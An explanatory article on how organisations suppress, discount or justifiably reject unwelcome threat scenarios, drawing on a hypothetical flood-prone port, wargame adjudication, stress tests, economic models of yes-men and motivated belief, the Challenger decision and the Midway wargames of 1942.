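# How organisations suppress or discount adverse threat scenarios in planning

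## What it means to suppress or discount a threat scenario

Armies, banks, port authorities and governments all plan for events that may never happen. Much of this work involves writing scenarios, which describe how events could unfold, such as a storm arriving at high tide, a rival landing troops or borrowers defaulting. Planners use them to decide what to buy, whom to train and where their defences are thin. An organisation can easily accept many scenarios because they call for more of what it already does. It is less comfortable with adverse scenarios, which are possible courses of events that cast the planner's own side, plans or assumptions in a bad light. Bank supervisors use the term slightly differently. In the Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), guidelines from the body that sets international banking standards, an adverse scenario is a set of economic and financial conditions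 much worse than expected, whether or not it reflects badly on anyone.

Adverse scenarios come in three kinds: an enemy beats the planners, the planners' own system fails, or the organisation itself endangers others. An invented port at the mouth of a river, behind a 4-metre flood wall and with a town upstream, could face all three. In the first scenario, smugglers bribe a guard and empty a container yard. In the second, the wall gives way in a storm that its designers expected it to withstand. In the third and most awkward, the deep channel that the port dredged for larger ships carries a storm surge up to the town.

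### Suppression, discounting and justified rejection

Suppose a port's plan leaves out a flood scenario. Somebody may have known that the scenario was credible and kept it out, which is suppression. The planners may have sincerely given it less probability or weight than the evidence supported, which is discounting. Or they may have weighed the evidence properly and found the flood too unlikely, or too expensive to guard against, to include. This last kind of rejection is justified, and every plan needs a good deal of it. In War Room's *Wargaming for catastrophe*, Stephen Downes-Martin of the US Naval War College gives the extreme example of a collision between the earth and a large comet, which he says is so catastrophic that it is not worth considering.

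All three look the same from outside because the scenario is missing, but records may distinguish them. Suppression tends to leave traces, such as a draft and a final report with different estimates, or an instruction to remove a page. To establish suppression, an investigator has to show that a particular person had the scenario and understood it. The lack of a written order is only weak evidence that nothing was suppressed. *The trickle-down of political and economic control*, a study of environmental scientists in government service, contrasts visible censorship with subtler suppression, in which people who want findings kept quiet use indirect influence and have no direct contact with the scientists.

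People who sincerely discount a threat act in private as they speak in public. A port manager who tells the board that a flood is unlikely, and who also keeps the only copy of the payroll in the basement, probably believes it. The evidence of discounting is the gap between the manager's estimate and the information available at the time. Often the manager also applies uneven standards of proof, such as requiring a second survey before accepting a forecast of 5 metres but accepting a forecast of 3 metres without one. Reviewers can also look for a guiding assumption, which is a belief about an adversary or a system on which the rest of a plan depends. Israelis call this the "conception".

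Planners who reject a scenario for good reasons can usually show that they wrote those reasons down at the time. The Basel Committee expects a bank that leaves a material risk out of its scenarios to explain and document the exclusion. Written reasons can still be bad, but other people can check them. The record is more useful if the planners also wrote down what would change their minds.

Some cases fall between failing to notice a threat and noticing it but failing to act. *Missed opportunities* (Harvard Gazette, 2014) quotes Max Bazerman, who thinks this is often true of people who see something puzzling, are already busy, suspect that the answer would make them unhappy and "just don't learn more". A port manager who cancels a second survey because the first looked bad doesn't know what the second would have shown, but knowingly chose not to find out.

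### Five points at which a scenario can be lost

The port's flood scenario has to get through several stages before it can affect anything, and it can disappear at each of them.

Planners may never think of a threat scenario. For example, they might list storm surges and river floods but not consider both arriving on the same night, which would bring the water to 5 metres.

Suppose a hydrologist does think of a flood higher than the wall. The port has hired consultants to study floods "up to the height of the wall", so the contract excludes anything higher. Such limits are often sensible, because no study covers everything. In *Wargame Pathologies*, a guide to how military games fail, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) call a scenario artificially constrained when it leaves out realistic options and the purpose of the exercise does not require the omission. A study of whether the wall is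 high enough would be artificially constrained if it excluded floods above the wall.

If a scenario is within scope and produces a result, somebody can still re-score that result. Suppose the port holds an exercise in which the flood submerges the electricity substation and the pumps stop. The director rules that the pumps came back after an hour, the exercise continues, and the final report records that the port coped. The director may be right, because the exercise designers may have forgotten a backup generator. Whether the ruling discounts the scenario depends on the reason for it, and on whether the director would have accepted an equally good reason for making the result worse.

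A result also has to reach the people who can use it, and it can fail to do so without anyone lying. The hydrologist's report gives the figure of 5 metres on page 60. The head of engineering's two-page summary mentions "some risk of overtopping in extreme conditions", and the board paper leaves the matter out.

Finally, the board may hear the hydrologist's scenario in full but defer the decision to the next budget, then do the same the year after. This case can be the hardest to judge, even though nothing is hidden, because the board has other needs to fund.

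Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman's earlier scheme for avoidable surprises has three stages, which West, in *Best In Brief*, summarises as recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. The five points used here add detail in the middle, where a recognised scenario can still be lost in a contract, a ruling or a summary. Suppression is possible at every point except imagining the scenario, because nobody can knowingly hide what nobody has imagined, although a manager can discourage people from looking.

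### Wargames

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make the decisions for each side. According to NATO's wargaming handbook, it needs players who make decisions, friction that makes deciding difficult, and consequences the players must respond to.

The designers begin with a scenario that sets out the opening situation, the players' mission and the forces available. By convention, Blue is one's own side, Red is the adversary and White is the control group that runs the game. In a typical game, each side decides on its moves and passes them to umpires. The umpires rule on what happened, a step called adjudication, and tell each side as much as it could plausibly have found out. Game time then moves forward and the next turn begins.

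The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes several ways to decide outcomes in a wargame. Umpires can rely on their own judgement and experience (free adjudication), follow fixed rules and data (rigid adjudication), or start from the result the rules give and modify or overrule it (semi-rigid adjudication). Players and umpires can also settle outcomes by collective opinion. The handbook warns that moderation, which pulls extreme results towards the average, can sideline important conclusions about how badly a plan copes with chance and bad luck.

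An umpire who overrules a bad result for Blue is sometimes correcting an error. Robert Rubel of the US Naval War College gives an example in an essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint. In a large game for students, Blue's air commanders kept complaining about their results. The staff eventually traced the problem to the computer model, which gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night, apparently because that part of the program dated from before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles.

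When a game explores capabilities that do not exist yet, Rubel also accepts a ruling that skips the detailed calculation, which gamers call a "hand wave". Rubel's condition is that umpires record their major assumptions, so that analysts can trace how each outcome came about. Without that record, it is very hard to tell afterwards whether a correction was honest or merely convenient.

A single game proves little, because players choose differently each time and chance plays a part. One run can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable, so a commander who loses and asks for another game may have a good reason. The UK Ministry of Defence describes how FMC Corporation, the maker of the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, used a game to examine a merger with a division of General Dynamics. The players concluded that a different merger would serve the company better. FMC's head disagreed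 and had them repeat the game several times with different assumptions. The answer stayed the same, which strengthened the finding, and the head accepted it. When the head asked why nobody had said that the original plan was a dumb idea, an employee replied, "Because it was your idea, boss."

In free play, each side may choose its own moves and could win, whereas in scripting the organisers fix events in advance. NATO considers scripted events a legitimate way to put pressure on players. A flood exercise in which the pumps always restart can train the pump crew, but it cannot test the port's plan for losing the pumps. Weuve and colleagues describe the extreme case, a game built to support a predetermined outcome, which a player breaks by trying to win. They add that designers can build such a game unintentionally.

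Planners of field exercises with real troops face the same choice between free play and a script. *Train to Outthink, Outmaneuver, and Outfight the Enemy* (Chang, 2022) describes a 15-day free-play exercise in Poland in 2021, in which three companies took turns fighting one another and acting as umpires. The umpires used written procedures to rule on casualties, and a scoring table gave 1 point for killing a rifleman, 25 for a company commander and 55 for destroying a fuel truck. Play was not wholly free, because the commander sometimes gave the teams intelligence to keep the exercise moving when they circled each other in the forest without meeting. Chang considers free play the better way to train, and one company cut the time it took to leave its base from almost four hours to 52 minutes in two days. But the article has no scripted exercise for comparison and relies heavily on the participants'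 enthusiasm as evidence.

### Red teams, stress tests and threat models

A red team is a group that attacks a plan, an assumption or a system from an adversary's or a critic's point of view. British military usage is narrower. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) distinguishes a red team, which rigorously analyses and challenges an organisation's plans and assumptions, from a red cell, which adopts the viewpoint of an adversary or another interested party and may play Red in a wargame. At the port, a red cell would plan the smugglers' raid, while a red team would question the security plan's assumption that the guards are honest.

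Formal red teams take time and people, so the 2021 edition encourages staff to use the techniques themselves, as a habit it calls a "red team mindset". However, staff are less detached from the plan than an outside group would be. Two related methods are also simpler to set up than a formal red team. A devil's advocate is a person or unit assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whatever they believe. In a premortem, planners suppose that their plan has already failed and explain why.

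A stress test is a calculation of how an institution would fare in a specified severe scenario. Say the port has reserves of €60 million, and a flood would cost it €30 million in repairs and €2 million for every day it stayed shut. After a ten-day closure it would have €10 million left, so it passes. A reverse stress test starts from the failure and works back to possible causes, which can turn up a scenario that nobody had thought to list. The port would run out of money on day 15, so planners would look for anything that could close it for 15 days, such as the loss of its only substation if a replacement takes months to arrive.

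ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes an exercise in which supervisors gave 110 banks an outcome, a fall of at least 3 percentage points in the ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets. Each bank had to write a geopolitical scenario that would cause it, without assuming any new government support. Most produced meaningful simulations, but some appeared overly optimistic about how far they could expand their business during a crisis, and many planned similar rescue measures that might work less well if every bank took them at once. This seems to be discounting within a scenario the banks had accepted as severe, and the results show no sign of concealment.

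The exercise also shows that a reassuring result can be ambiguous. Some banks needed very severe shocks to lose the required capital. According to ECB Banking Supervision, a bank that needs an implausibly severe shock may have a low risk profile, or its model may not be sensitive enough to adverse conditions.

A threat model is an account of who or what could cause harm, by what route, and with what result. The term is used mainly in computer security. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* lists the four questions practitioners use to build the account: what the team is building, how it could go wrong, what the team will do in response, and whether that work was good enough. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* notes that "threat" can mean a stated intention to do harm or a weakness such as an unprotected connection, and some security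 specialists use it for the attacker. A port that thinks only of attackers will list smugglers but leave out weaknesses such as its own dredged channel. Companies that build the most advanced AI systems face similar choices when they write frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on which severe risks they assess and what they will do about them.

### How to judge a case

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable once it is known to have happened. After a port floods, for example, a hydrologist's warning on page 60 of a report looks unmistakable. The bias makes almost any planner look negligent, and it makes the false alarms that planners also received easy to overlook. Limiting its effect requires asking the same questions of every case: what people knew, who knew it, when they knew it, and what they would have had to spend or give up to act on it.

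The first three parts establish who was responsible. If the 5-metre estimate reached the head of engineering in March and the board approved the flood plan in June without seeing the estimate, then the information never got from the engineer to the board, and the board's failure to act needs a different explanation from the engineer's silence. Dates matter because evidence improves over time, and a rough first estimate may justify only a second survey.

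Critics most easily forget the cost of protection. Suppose that the flood would do €200 million of damage to the port and the town, and that a higher wall would cost €70 million, last 50 years and prevent all of it. If the chance of the flood is 1 in 100 each year, the expected damage is €2 million a year, or €100 million over the life of the wall, and the wall is worth building. If the chance is 1 in 500, the expected damage over 50 years is €20 million, and on money alone the board can reasonably decline. Whether the board should build the wall therefore depends on which probability the evidence supported at the time, and a planner who understates a 1 in 100 chance as 1 in 500 has in effect made the decision for the board.

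There may also be a cheaper step, such as raising the substation. If that costs €3 million and would prevent a quarter of the damage, it saves an expected €25 million at the higher probability and €5 million at the lower one, which is more than it costs in both cases. A board that turned down the wall might have a good defence, but if it had also heard about the substation, it would need a different defence for leaving it where it was.

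## Why organisations avoid unwelcome scenarios

Researchers have offered several explanations for why a port's board might keep planning for a 3-metre flood after its hydrologist has calculated a 5-metre one. Economists have proposed that employees gain by agreeing with their superiors, and also that whole groups gain, for a while, by staying hopeful. Sociologists and management researchers have studied how people learn to keep quiet and how odd results become routine. Others focus on the organisation itself, which may have to ignore some of what its members know in order to go on working. Any of these could explain the port's plan, but they differ over who knew about the flood and what would have made them say so.

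### Agreeing with the boss

Employers often can't check whether an employee's answer is right, but they can compare it with what the supervisor already thinks. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows why employees whose pay depends on that comparison come to agree with the supervisor. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model using a boss who wants an employee to work hard at estimating some number and who has a rougher estimate of the same number. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can reward hard work only by paying more when the two estimates are close, so the employee gains by finding out what the boss thinks.

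Suppose the port's head of engineering pays the hydrologist a bonus of €10,000, minus €2,000 times the square of the gap, in metres, between the hydrologist's flood estimate and the head's private one. The scheme works well as long as the hydrologist has no idea what the head thinks. Both estimates scatter around the true height, so the hydrologist's best guess at the head's figure is their own honest estimate. Careful work also earns a larger expected bonus. Say the head's estimate and a rough calculation by the hydrologist each have an average squared error of 1 square metre, while a proper survey has an average squared error of 0.25. If the errors are independent, doing the survey instead of the rough calculation lowers the expected squared gap from 2 to 1.25 and raises the expected bonus from €6,000 to €7,500.

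Suppose the survey gives 5 metres and a colleague mentions that the head has 3 in mind. The colleague could be mistaken, so the hydrologist gives the hint three quarters of the weight and the survey one quarter, and concludes that the head's figure is most likely 3.5 metres. If the colleague was right, reporting 3.5 metres earns €9,500 and reporting 5 metres earns €2,000. The hydrologist reports 3.5 metres, which is below the top of the port's 4-metre wall. The head sees two estimates that nearly agree and may feel reassured, but can't work out that the survey gave 5 metres without knowing what the colleague said. A hydrologist who knew the head's exact figure could report it, collect the full €10,000 and skip the survey.

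Nobody in this example dislikes bad news. The head would rather have the true figure, and the hydrologist still privately believes the figure is 5 metres. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honesty. The pressure to conform is also likely to make decisions more centralised.

Other economists have disputed how general the result is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, prove that an optimally designed contract can secure both hard work and a truthful report. Conformity is then a fault of particular contracts, although the proof doesn't show how many employers write good ones. Cummins and Nyman (2013) find in a model that paying employees by rank can turn them into yes men, and that individual contracts reduce the problem. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*,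 describe incentives that have the opposite effect. An employee may defy an instruction in order to look able, because only the employee knows how good their own information is.

Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's "A Theory of 'Yes Men'"*, objects that firms run by yes men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the lasting problem is in government. The objection seems right for errors that show up every quarter, but it is much less convincing for rare disasters, because a port that underestimates a once-in-a-century flood may be more profitable than a careful rival for decades.

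Real bosses often announce their opinions, even though in the model this destroys the value of asking anyone else. *Why Yes Men* suggests that they do this because they have bosses of their own, who would think less of a manager whose staff disagreed with them. Some bosses also seem to dislike bad news itself, which they would have no reason to do if they only wanted an accurate estimate. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) reports a laboratory experiment by Ethan Burris of the University of Texas at Austin, in which leaders often reacted badly to suggestions that their favoured course might have problems.

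### Hope that spreads

In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) explains how a group could ignore a warning that every member had received, even if no superior rewarded them for ignoring it. In his explanation, people enjoy looking forward to success and suffer while waiting for failure, so they benefit from a hopeful belief until the truth comes out.

Imagine five managers who run the port's expansion together. Each chooses whether to put effort into it, at a cost of 1, and each later receives

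θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

where effort is 1 or 0, θ is the value of the project and α is the weight of a member's own effort. Let α be 0.2, and let θ be 10 if the expansion is sound and −10 if it is flawed, say because the deeper channel will carry a storm surge into the town. While they wait, the managers also feel hope or dread worth a quarter of whatever payoff they expect. Bénabou calls this fraction s.

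Before they choose, all five receive the same news, which is good with a probability of 80 per cent. A manager who receives bad news can accept it and stop work, or deny it (by ignoring it, explaining it away or forgetting it) and carry on working. But deniers know that they would remember good news whether the news was good or bad, so they are only 80 per cent confident that it was good. To keep the sums short, the example leaves out the discounting of later payoffs and any direct cost of denial, both of which Bénabou allows for.

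Suppose the news is bad. One manager's total payoff depends on the other four as follows.

| | The others accept the news | The others deny it |
|---|---|---|
| This manager accepts it | 0 | −10 |
| This manager denies it | −1.1 | −9.5 |

If everyone accepts the news, the project stops and nobody loses anything. A lone denier spends 1 on effort and later loses 2, which outweighs the 1.9 that hope is worth in the meantime. In the right-hand column, the other four press on with a flawed project, which costs the manager 8 whatever the manager does. A manager who accepts this also suffers 2 of dread, for a total of −10. A manager who joins the denial eventually loses 10 and spends 1 on effort, but until then expects an average gain of 6, and that hope is worth 1.5. The total is −9.5, so denial is now the better choice.

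In general, the gain from denying bad news rather than accepting it is

−c + (1 + s)αθL + sr[θH − θL + (1 − α)λθL]

where c is the cost of effort, θH and θL are the project's values after good and bad news, r is the denier's confidence that the news was good, and λ is the share of the others who accept bad news. Other people's attitudes enter only through λ, which is multiplied by sr(1 − α)θL. When θL is negative, a fall in λ raises the whole sum. One member's denial therefore makes denial more attractive to the rest whenever carrying on with a bad project harms them. In the example each colleague who goes into denial adds 0.4 to the gain, which climbs from −1.1 through −0.7, −0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5. A manager with these beliefs holds out while two colleagues are in denial and gives in when a third joins them.

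The same group can settle into either pattern if (1 − q)(θH − θL) is smaller than (1 − α)(−θL), where q is the probability of good news, and s is neither too low nor too high. Here the two sides are 4 and 8, and s has to lie between about 0.21 and 0.3. The left side reflects how much better a member feels for believing the project is good, and the right side reflects the losses a member suffers from colleagues' delusions. If the project would still do some good after bad news, θL is positive and the effect reverses, because colleagues who press on make the news less frightening and easier to accept. Bénabou's example is bank staff issuing plain mortgages in a mild recession, and he treats this kind of optimism as valuable morale.

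Bénabou's model has several implications that the yes-man model lacks. Denial should be most common where members' fates are closely tied and they can't easily leave. Within such a group, worse news can drive realistic people into denial. Subordinates who depend heavily on a leader's decisions should come to sincerely share the leader's optimism, whereas Prendergast's employees only pretend to. People may also avoid getting the information at all, like the port manager who cancelled a second survey. Bénabou finds the same contagion in a version of the model where members choose whether to learn the news but nobody distorts it.

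The model also explains why a group might want protection for dissenters before it knows the news and resent them afterwards. Harmful denial leaves members worse off even in good times, because people who habitually forget bad news can never fully trust good news. Members would therefore vote in advance for whistle-blower protections or a devil's advocate. Once the bad news has arrived and the money is spent, they resent dissenters, who can then only take away their hope.

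Laboratory experiments support the claim that individuals discount bad news. Bénabou cites studies by Eil and Rao and by Möbius and colleagues, who repeatedly gave people information about how they ranked on IQ or attractiveness and paid them for accurate estimates. Participants adjusted their estimates too little after bad news and came closer to the correct adjustment after good news. A significant fraction paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when ranks were assigned at random, so it did not come from a general weakness at arithmetic. There was much less evidence that such beliefs spread from person to person. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated belief at the level of a firm or a market, and relied on case studies and official inquiries instead.

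### Silence, groupthink and routine

Both economic models describe people who respond to a warning, but in many workplaces nobody gives one. Morrison and Milliken (2000) argue in *Organizational silence* that powerful forces in many organisations cause employees to withhold information about possible problems, and that this silence stems more from the organisation than from individual timidity. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version, they trace it to two sources. Top managers fear negative feedback, which they find less believable and more threatening when it comes from below. Many also believe, though they rarely say so, that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health.

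Managers who think like this centralise decisions and don't ask for feedback, or ask only people who are likely to agree with them. Employees talk to each other about what happens to people who speak up, and can come to believe that it is riskier than it is. If someone criticises a plan and then misses a promotion for another reason, colleagues may blame the criticism. Top managers mistake the resulting silence for consensus. Morrison and Milliken expect the problem to be worst in hierarchies with many levels and under a top team that has been together for a long time.

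Their evidence on how common silence is deserves some caution. In their interviews with working MBA students, 85 per cent had at some point felt unable to raise a concern. Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* gives the same percentage for a 2003 study of 40 full-time employees, which may well rest on the same interviews. NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* adds that these employees' concerns ranged from ethics to improvements in workflow, and that their third most common reason for keeping quiet was believing that speaking up would make no difference. Many employees have felt unable to speak up, then, but the figures don't show how often anyone withholds a serious threat. The belief that speaking up is futile also fits poorly with the yes-man model, since a subordinate who expects to be ignored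 has no particular figure to agree with.

The psychologist Irving Janis had earlier looked for the causes inside small groups of decision-makers. In 1972 he studied American foreign policy decisions, including the failed Bay of Pigs landing, the Cuban missile crisis and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He gave the name "groupthink" to a cluster of symptoms in the decisions that went badly. Bénabou's list of them includes an illusion of invulnerability, collective rationalisation, pressure on dissenters, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and self-appointed "mindguards", members who shield the group from unwelcome information. Janis thought the group's closeness was an important cause.

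Later tests have given more support to Janis's practical advice about leaders than to his theory that close-knit groups are more prone to groupthink. *A laboratory test of some implications of Janis's groupthink hypothesis* (Flowers, 1977) varied how well team members knew one another and how open their leader was to other views. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but closeness made no difference. *Assessing political group dynamics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 1992) coded historical accounts of government decisions, traced the symptoms of groupthink to faulty procedures, and found no clear role for closeness or stress. Janis's own evidence is also limited because he chose the failures he studied knowing how they had ended.

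In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan identifies the normalisation of deviance as a cause. People accept a small departure from what they expected, nothing terrible follows, and they use the accepted result as the baseline for judging the next one. This requires neither fear nor a close-knit group.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to reach them. After a flight in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring. They analysed the damage, judged that there was enough margin, and kept flying. As further flights came back with damage, they widened the range they considered acceptable. On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger was due to launch, unusually cold weather was forecast. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53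 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the evidence, which was mixed because a ring had also been damaged on a warm day. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, overruled their engineers and withdrew the objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan argues that the managers sincerely thought the risk acceptable and were following workplace rules that required numbers to support an objection. Critics can point to people who never came to see the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failed joint could kill people. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself to accommodate a major customer, which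 sounds more like Prendergast's subordinate. Vaughan's account explains the years of accepted damage better than it explains the evening of the call. The engineers had already made their recommendation, and their managers changed position between the two halves of the call without any new data on the cold.

### Protecting the organisation

A port that tells its insurers and the town that it is safe has a reason to leave the 5-metre flood out of its plans, even if none of its managers has a bonus at stake. The anthropologist Steve Rayner, in *Uncomfortable knowledge* (2012), argues that people and institutions can act only on a simplified, consistent version of the world and must exclude knowledge that contradicts it. According to Breakthrough Journal's *Uncomfortable Knowledge*, Rayner added "unknown knowns", things people know but pretend not to, to Donald Rumsfeld's known knowns, known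 unknowns and unknown unknowns. Rayner thought some exclusion of knowledge was unavoidable, so a missing scenario does not prove bad faith.

Rayner names four ways institutions avoid such knowledge. In denial, the port refuses to engage with the hydrologist's report. In dismissal, it reads the report but rejects it as wrong or irrelevant, perhaps because one tide gauge was faulty. In diversion, it starts an activity that draws attention elsewhere, such as a working party on flood signs. Displacement is the hardest to spot because the port does work, but on a representation of the problem. Its engineers spend three years refining a computer model of the wall while the wall itself stays at 4 metres. Each of these can also be an honest response. A faulty gauge is a good reason to reject a reading, and a better model may show that the wall is high enough. Rayner's categories therefore describe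 how an organisation handled a scenario, and someone still has to check whether its reasons were good.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke uses the term "fantasy documents" for detailed plans that reassure regulators and the public that somebody can control a disaster when nobody knows how. Examples include plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating the area around a nuclear power station and recovering from a nuclear war. Planners often make these tasks look manageable by likening them to something familiar, such as comparing an evacuation to a large rush hour.

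Planners may believe every word of a fantasy document, and any plan for an unprecedented event will lack a record of success. Whether the organisation acts as if it means to use a plan is stronger evidence of whether the plan is a fantasy. A port that intends to move 2,000 people in a night, for example, will have booked buses and tried them out. Breakthrough Journal makes a similar charge about the United States' decision, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, to screen arrivals from China when no test for the virus existed. It doubts that the officials who did the screening expected it to work, but offers no evidence of what they thought.

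Unlike an explanation based on personal incentives, this one predicts that avoidance will be strongest where a scenario threatens the organisation's permission to operate or its account of its purpose, and that the avoidance will persist when managers change. The port would add the smugglers' raid on the container yard to its plan without much trouble, since the answer is more guards, but it would resist adding the surge running up its own dredged channel.

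### Telling the explanations apart

An investigator can look for three kinds of evidence: what insiders privately knew, whether they risked their own money or lives on what they said they believed, and whether their reports changed when the rewards changed. The entries below for routine and self-protection are inferences, because Vaughan, Rayner and Clarke did not present their accounts in these terms.

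| Explanation | Private knowledge | Own money or safety | After rewards change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Subordinates know the worse figure | They guard against it in private | Reports change quickly |
| Motivated belief | Most have talked themselves out of it | They bet on the hopeful view | Pay for accuracy alone changes little |
| Silence | Many know and tell one another | They guard against it in private | Reports change slowly, as trust returns |
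| Routine | People know the odd result but think it harmless | They would take the risk themselves | Little changes until the standard of evidence does |
| Self-protection | Some know, outside the official version | They don't rely on the official plan | Change comes when outsiders demand something else |

This section leaves out groupthink because Janis's symptoms include both self-censorship, which requires group members to have private doubts, and an illusion of invulnerability, which rules those doubts out. Almost any finding about what members privately knew would therefore fit the theory.

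Messages and notes written before the event are the best guide to what people knew, because witnesses to a disaster tend to remember more doubt than they had. Evidence that people privately knew of a threat can't by itself show whether the cause was incentives or silence. The content of the reports can help, since a yes man submits a figure that leans towards the boss's known opinion, while a silent employee submits nothing, even on questions where the boss has no opinion. The response to confidential warnings also helps. Bénabou argues that if fear of speaking in public were the whole problem, a boss ought to welcome a private warning. Yet before Enron collapsed, a vice-president sent the company's head a memo about its troubles, and the memo made no difference.

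What people do with their own money is better evidence of their beliefs than what they report, because it is harder to fake. Bénabou cites research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. That counts against the idea that bankers simply hid what they knew because their bonuses depended on it. Staff at Bear Stearns still held 30 per cent of the bank's shares on its last day, but this is weaker evidence, because people also keep shares out of loyalty or inertia. Neither fact explains why the bankers were so optimistic. Someone who had watched house prices rise at work for years might expect them to keep rising even without hoping for it. This kind of evidence also doesn't help when decision-makers risk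 other people's lives, as the managers who cleared Challenger to fly did.

Changing the rewards is the closest an employer can come to an experiment that separates yes men from sincere believers. If the port stopped paying for agreement and paid for forecasts that later proved accurate, a yes man's forecasts should improve within a round or two, while a sincere believer's should barely change. In a study by Mayraz that Bénabou describes, people assigned to be buyers or sellers predicted a future price, and their predictions varied with what they stood to gain even though they were paid for accuracy. In Bénabou's model, people do become more realistic when they stand to lose more personally by acting on a mistake, so an employer would learn more by changing those personal stakes separately from the reward for accuracy.

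Reports that stay the same are difficult to interpret. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people judged the lengths of lines after others in the room had deliberately given wrong answers, and many went along with the group. PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (2023) describes a replication by Franzen and Mader, who expected that paying for correct answers would eliminate the effect, but it did not. Their participants also conformed 38 per cent of the time on political statements. So a hydrologist who keeps reporting 3.5 metres under the new bonus may believe it, or may dislike being the only person in the room who says 5. On Morrison and Milliken's account, staff who have learned to distrust management can also remain cynical when it starts asking for bad news, and an employer who checks after one quarter could easily mistake their caution for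 agreement.

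## Midway 1942 and Millennium Challenge 2002, two wargames whose losses were reversed

A wargame can produce an adverse scenario that no planner would have proposed, and its organisers must then decide whether the result stands. In May 1942 the Japanese navy rehearsed its coming attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the central Pacific. By the usual account, it lost an aircraft carrier in the game and later put the ship back into play. In July 2002 the American armed forces lost much of a simulated fleet early in an exercise called Millennium Challenge 2002, and the organisers restored most of it. Writers have told the two stories together since at least October 2002, when the U.S. Naval Institute published a column that did so.

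The evidence is much stronger for Millennium Challenge than for Midway. The best-known part of the Midway story rests on one man's memoir. The officer who commanded Red in Millennium Challenge wrote a report three days before the exercise ended and copied the controllers' messages into it.

### The games aboard the Yamato

Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, commander of Japan's Combined Fleet, held the Midway games aboard the battleship Yamato from 1 to 4 May 1942. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, ran them and served as chief umpire, so an officer with a stake in the plan made the final rulings on its results. The plan was based on the assumption that the Americans were demoralised and would have to be lured into battle. *Battle of Midway* (Cox, 2017), an overview by the director of the US Navy's history office, quotes the Japanese operations order as saying that the enemy "lacks the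 will to fight". Yamamoto therefore spread out the fleet to hide its size and kept the battleships several hundred miles behind the carriers, too far away to support them.

Retellings often mix up two incidents from the games. In the first, the Japanese officer playing Red sent the American carriers out earlier than the plan allowed for. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the real American commander, did much the same a month later, when the carriers lay in wait north-east of Midway. Cox writes that an umpire ruled the Red player's actions "impossible" and that the Japanese got their lost ships back. Cox took most of the article's casualty figures from Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully's history *Shattered Sword* (2005), and recommends the book, but gives no source for this story. The detail about restored ships also seems to come partly from the second incident.

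In the 1942 wargame, Red's bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers, according to *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* by Rob Doane, curator of the Naval War College Museum. An umpire rolled dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink both Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki overruled the umpire and cut the hits to three, so Kaga sank but Akagi survived. Kaga was afloat again in a later game about the next operation, against New Caledonia and Fiji.

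According to the October 2002 column, which cites no source, the umpires themselves cancelled the sinkings because they did not want to offend their superiors. That would make them yes men of the kind Prendergast described. In the museum's version, the umpire gave an unwelcome ruling and his superior, Ugaki, set it aside. The difference affects the remedy, because braver umpires would not have helped if Ugaki could overrule them.

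### A witness with a record of invention

The story about the bomb hits comes from Fuchida Mitsuo, who led the air attack on Pearl Harbor and commanded Akagi's air group in May 1942. Fuchida attended all four days of the games and described them in a 1951 book, written with a co-author for Japanese readers who had become critical of their wartime leaders. In the book, every operation in the games went "without the slightest difficulty", largely because Ugaki kept overruling the umpires. According to the Naval War College Museum, no records of the games survived the war, and no other account confirms that Ugaki changed the result of the bombing.

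Fuchida was wrong about other things. Wargamespace's *Divebombers Mr Rico Zillions of Em* (2014) summarises his account of the real battle, in which the Japanese were minutes from launching a strike that could have crippled the American carriers when the dive-bombers arrived. Historians accepted this for decades, but Japanese records later showed that the aircraft were still in their hangars, and Cox puts the launch at least 45 minutes away. Fuchida also falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender aboard the USS Missouri.

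Fuchida's reliability is still disputed. Parshall (2010), in *Reflecting on Fuchida, or "A Tale of Three Whoppers"*, attacked it in the Naval War College Review. Bennett (2013), in *Research & Debate*, replied that Parshall had set out to "bury Fuchida" and that a fixed conclusion is a poor starting point for historical analysis. Polmar (2017), in *Direct from Genda*, sided with Bennett but published a letter from another officer on Akagi's bridge, who remembered no heated argument about attacking Pearl Harbor again. Fuchida's story of such an argument is one of those in dispute. Polmar's evidence is about Pearl Harbor, so it can't settle what happened aboard the Yamato.

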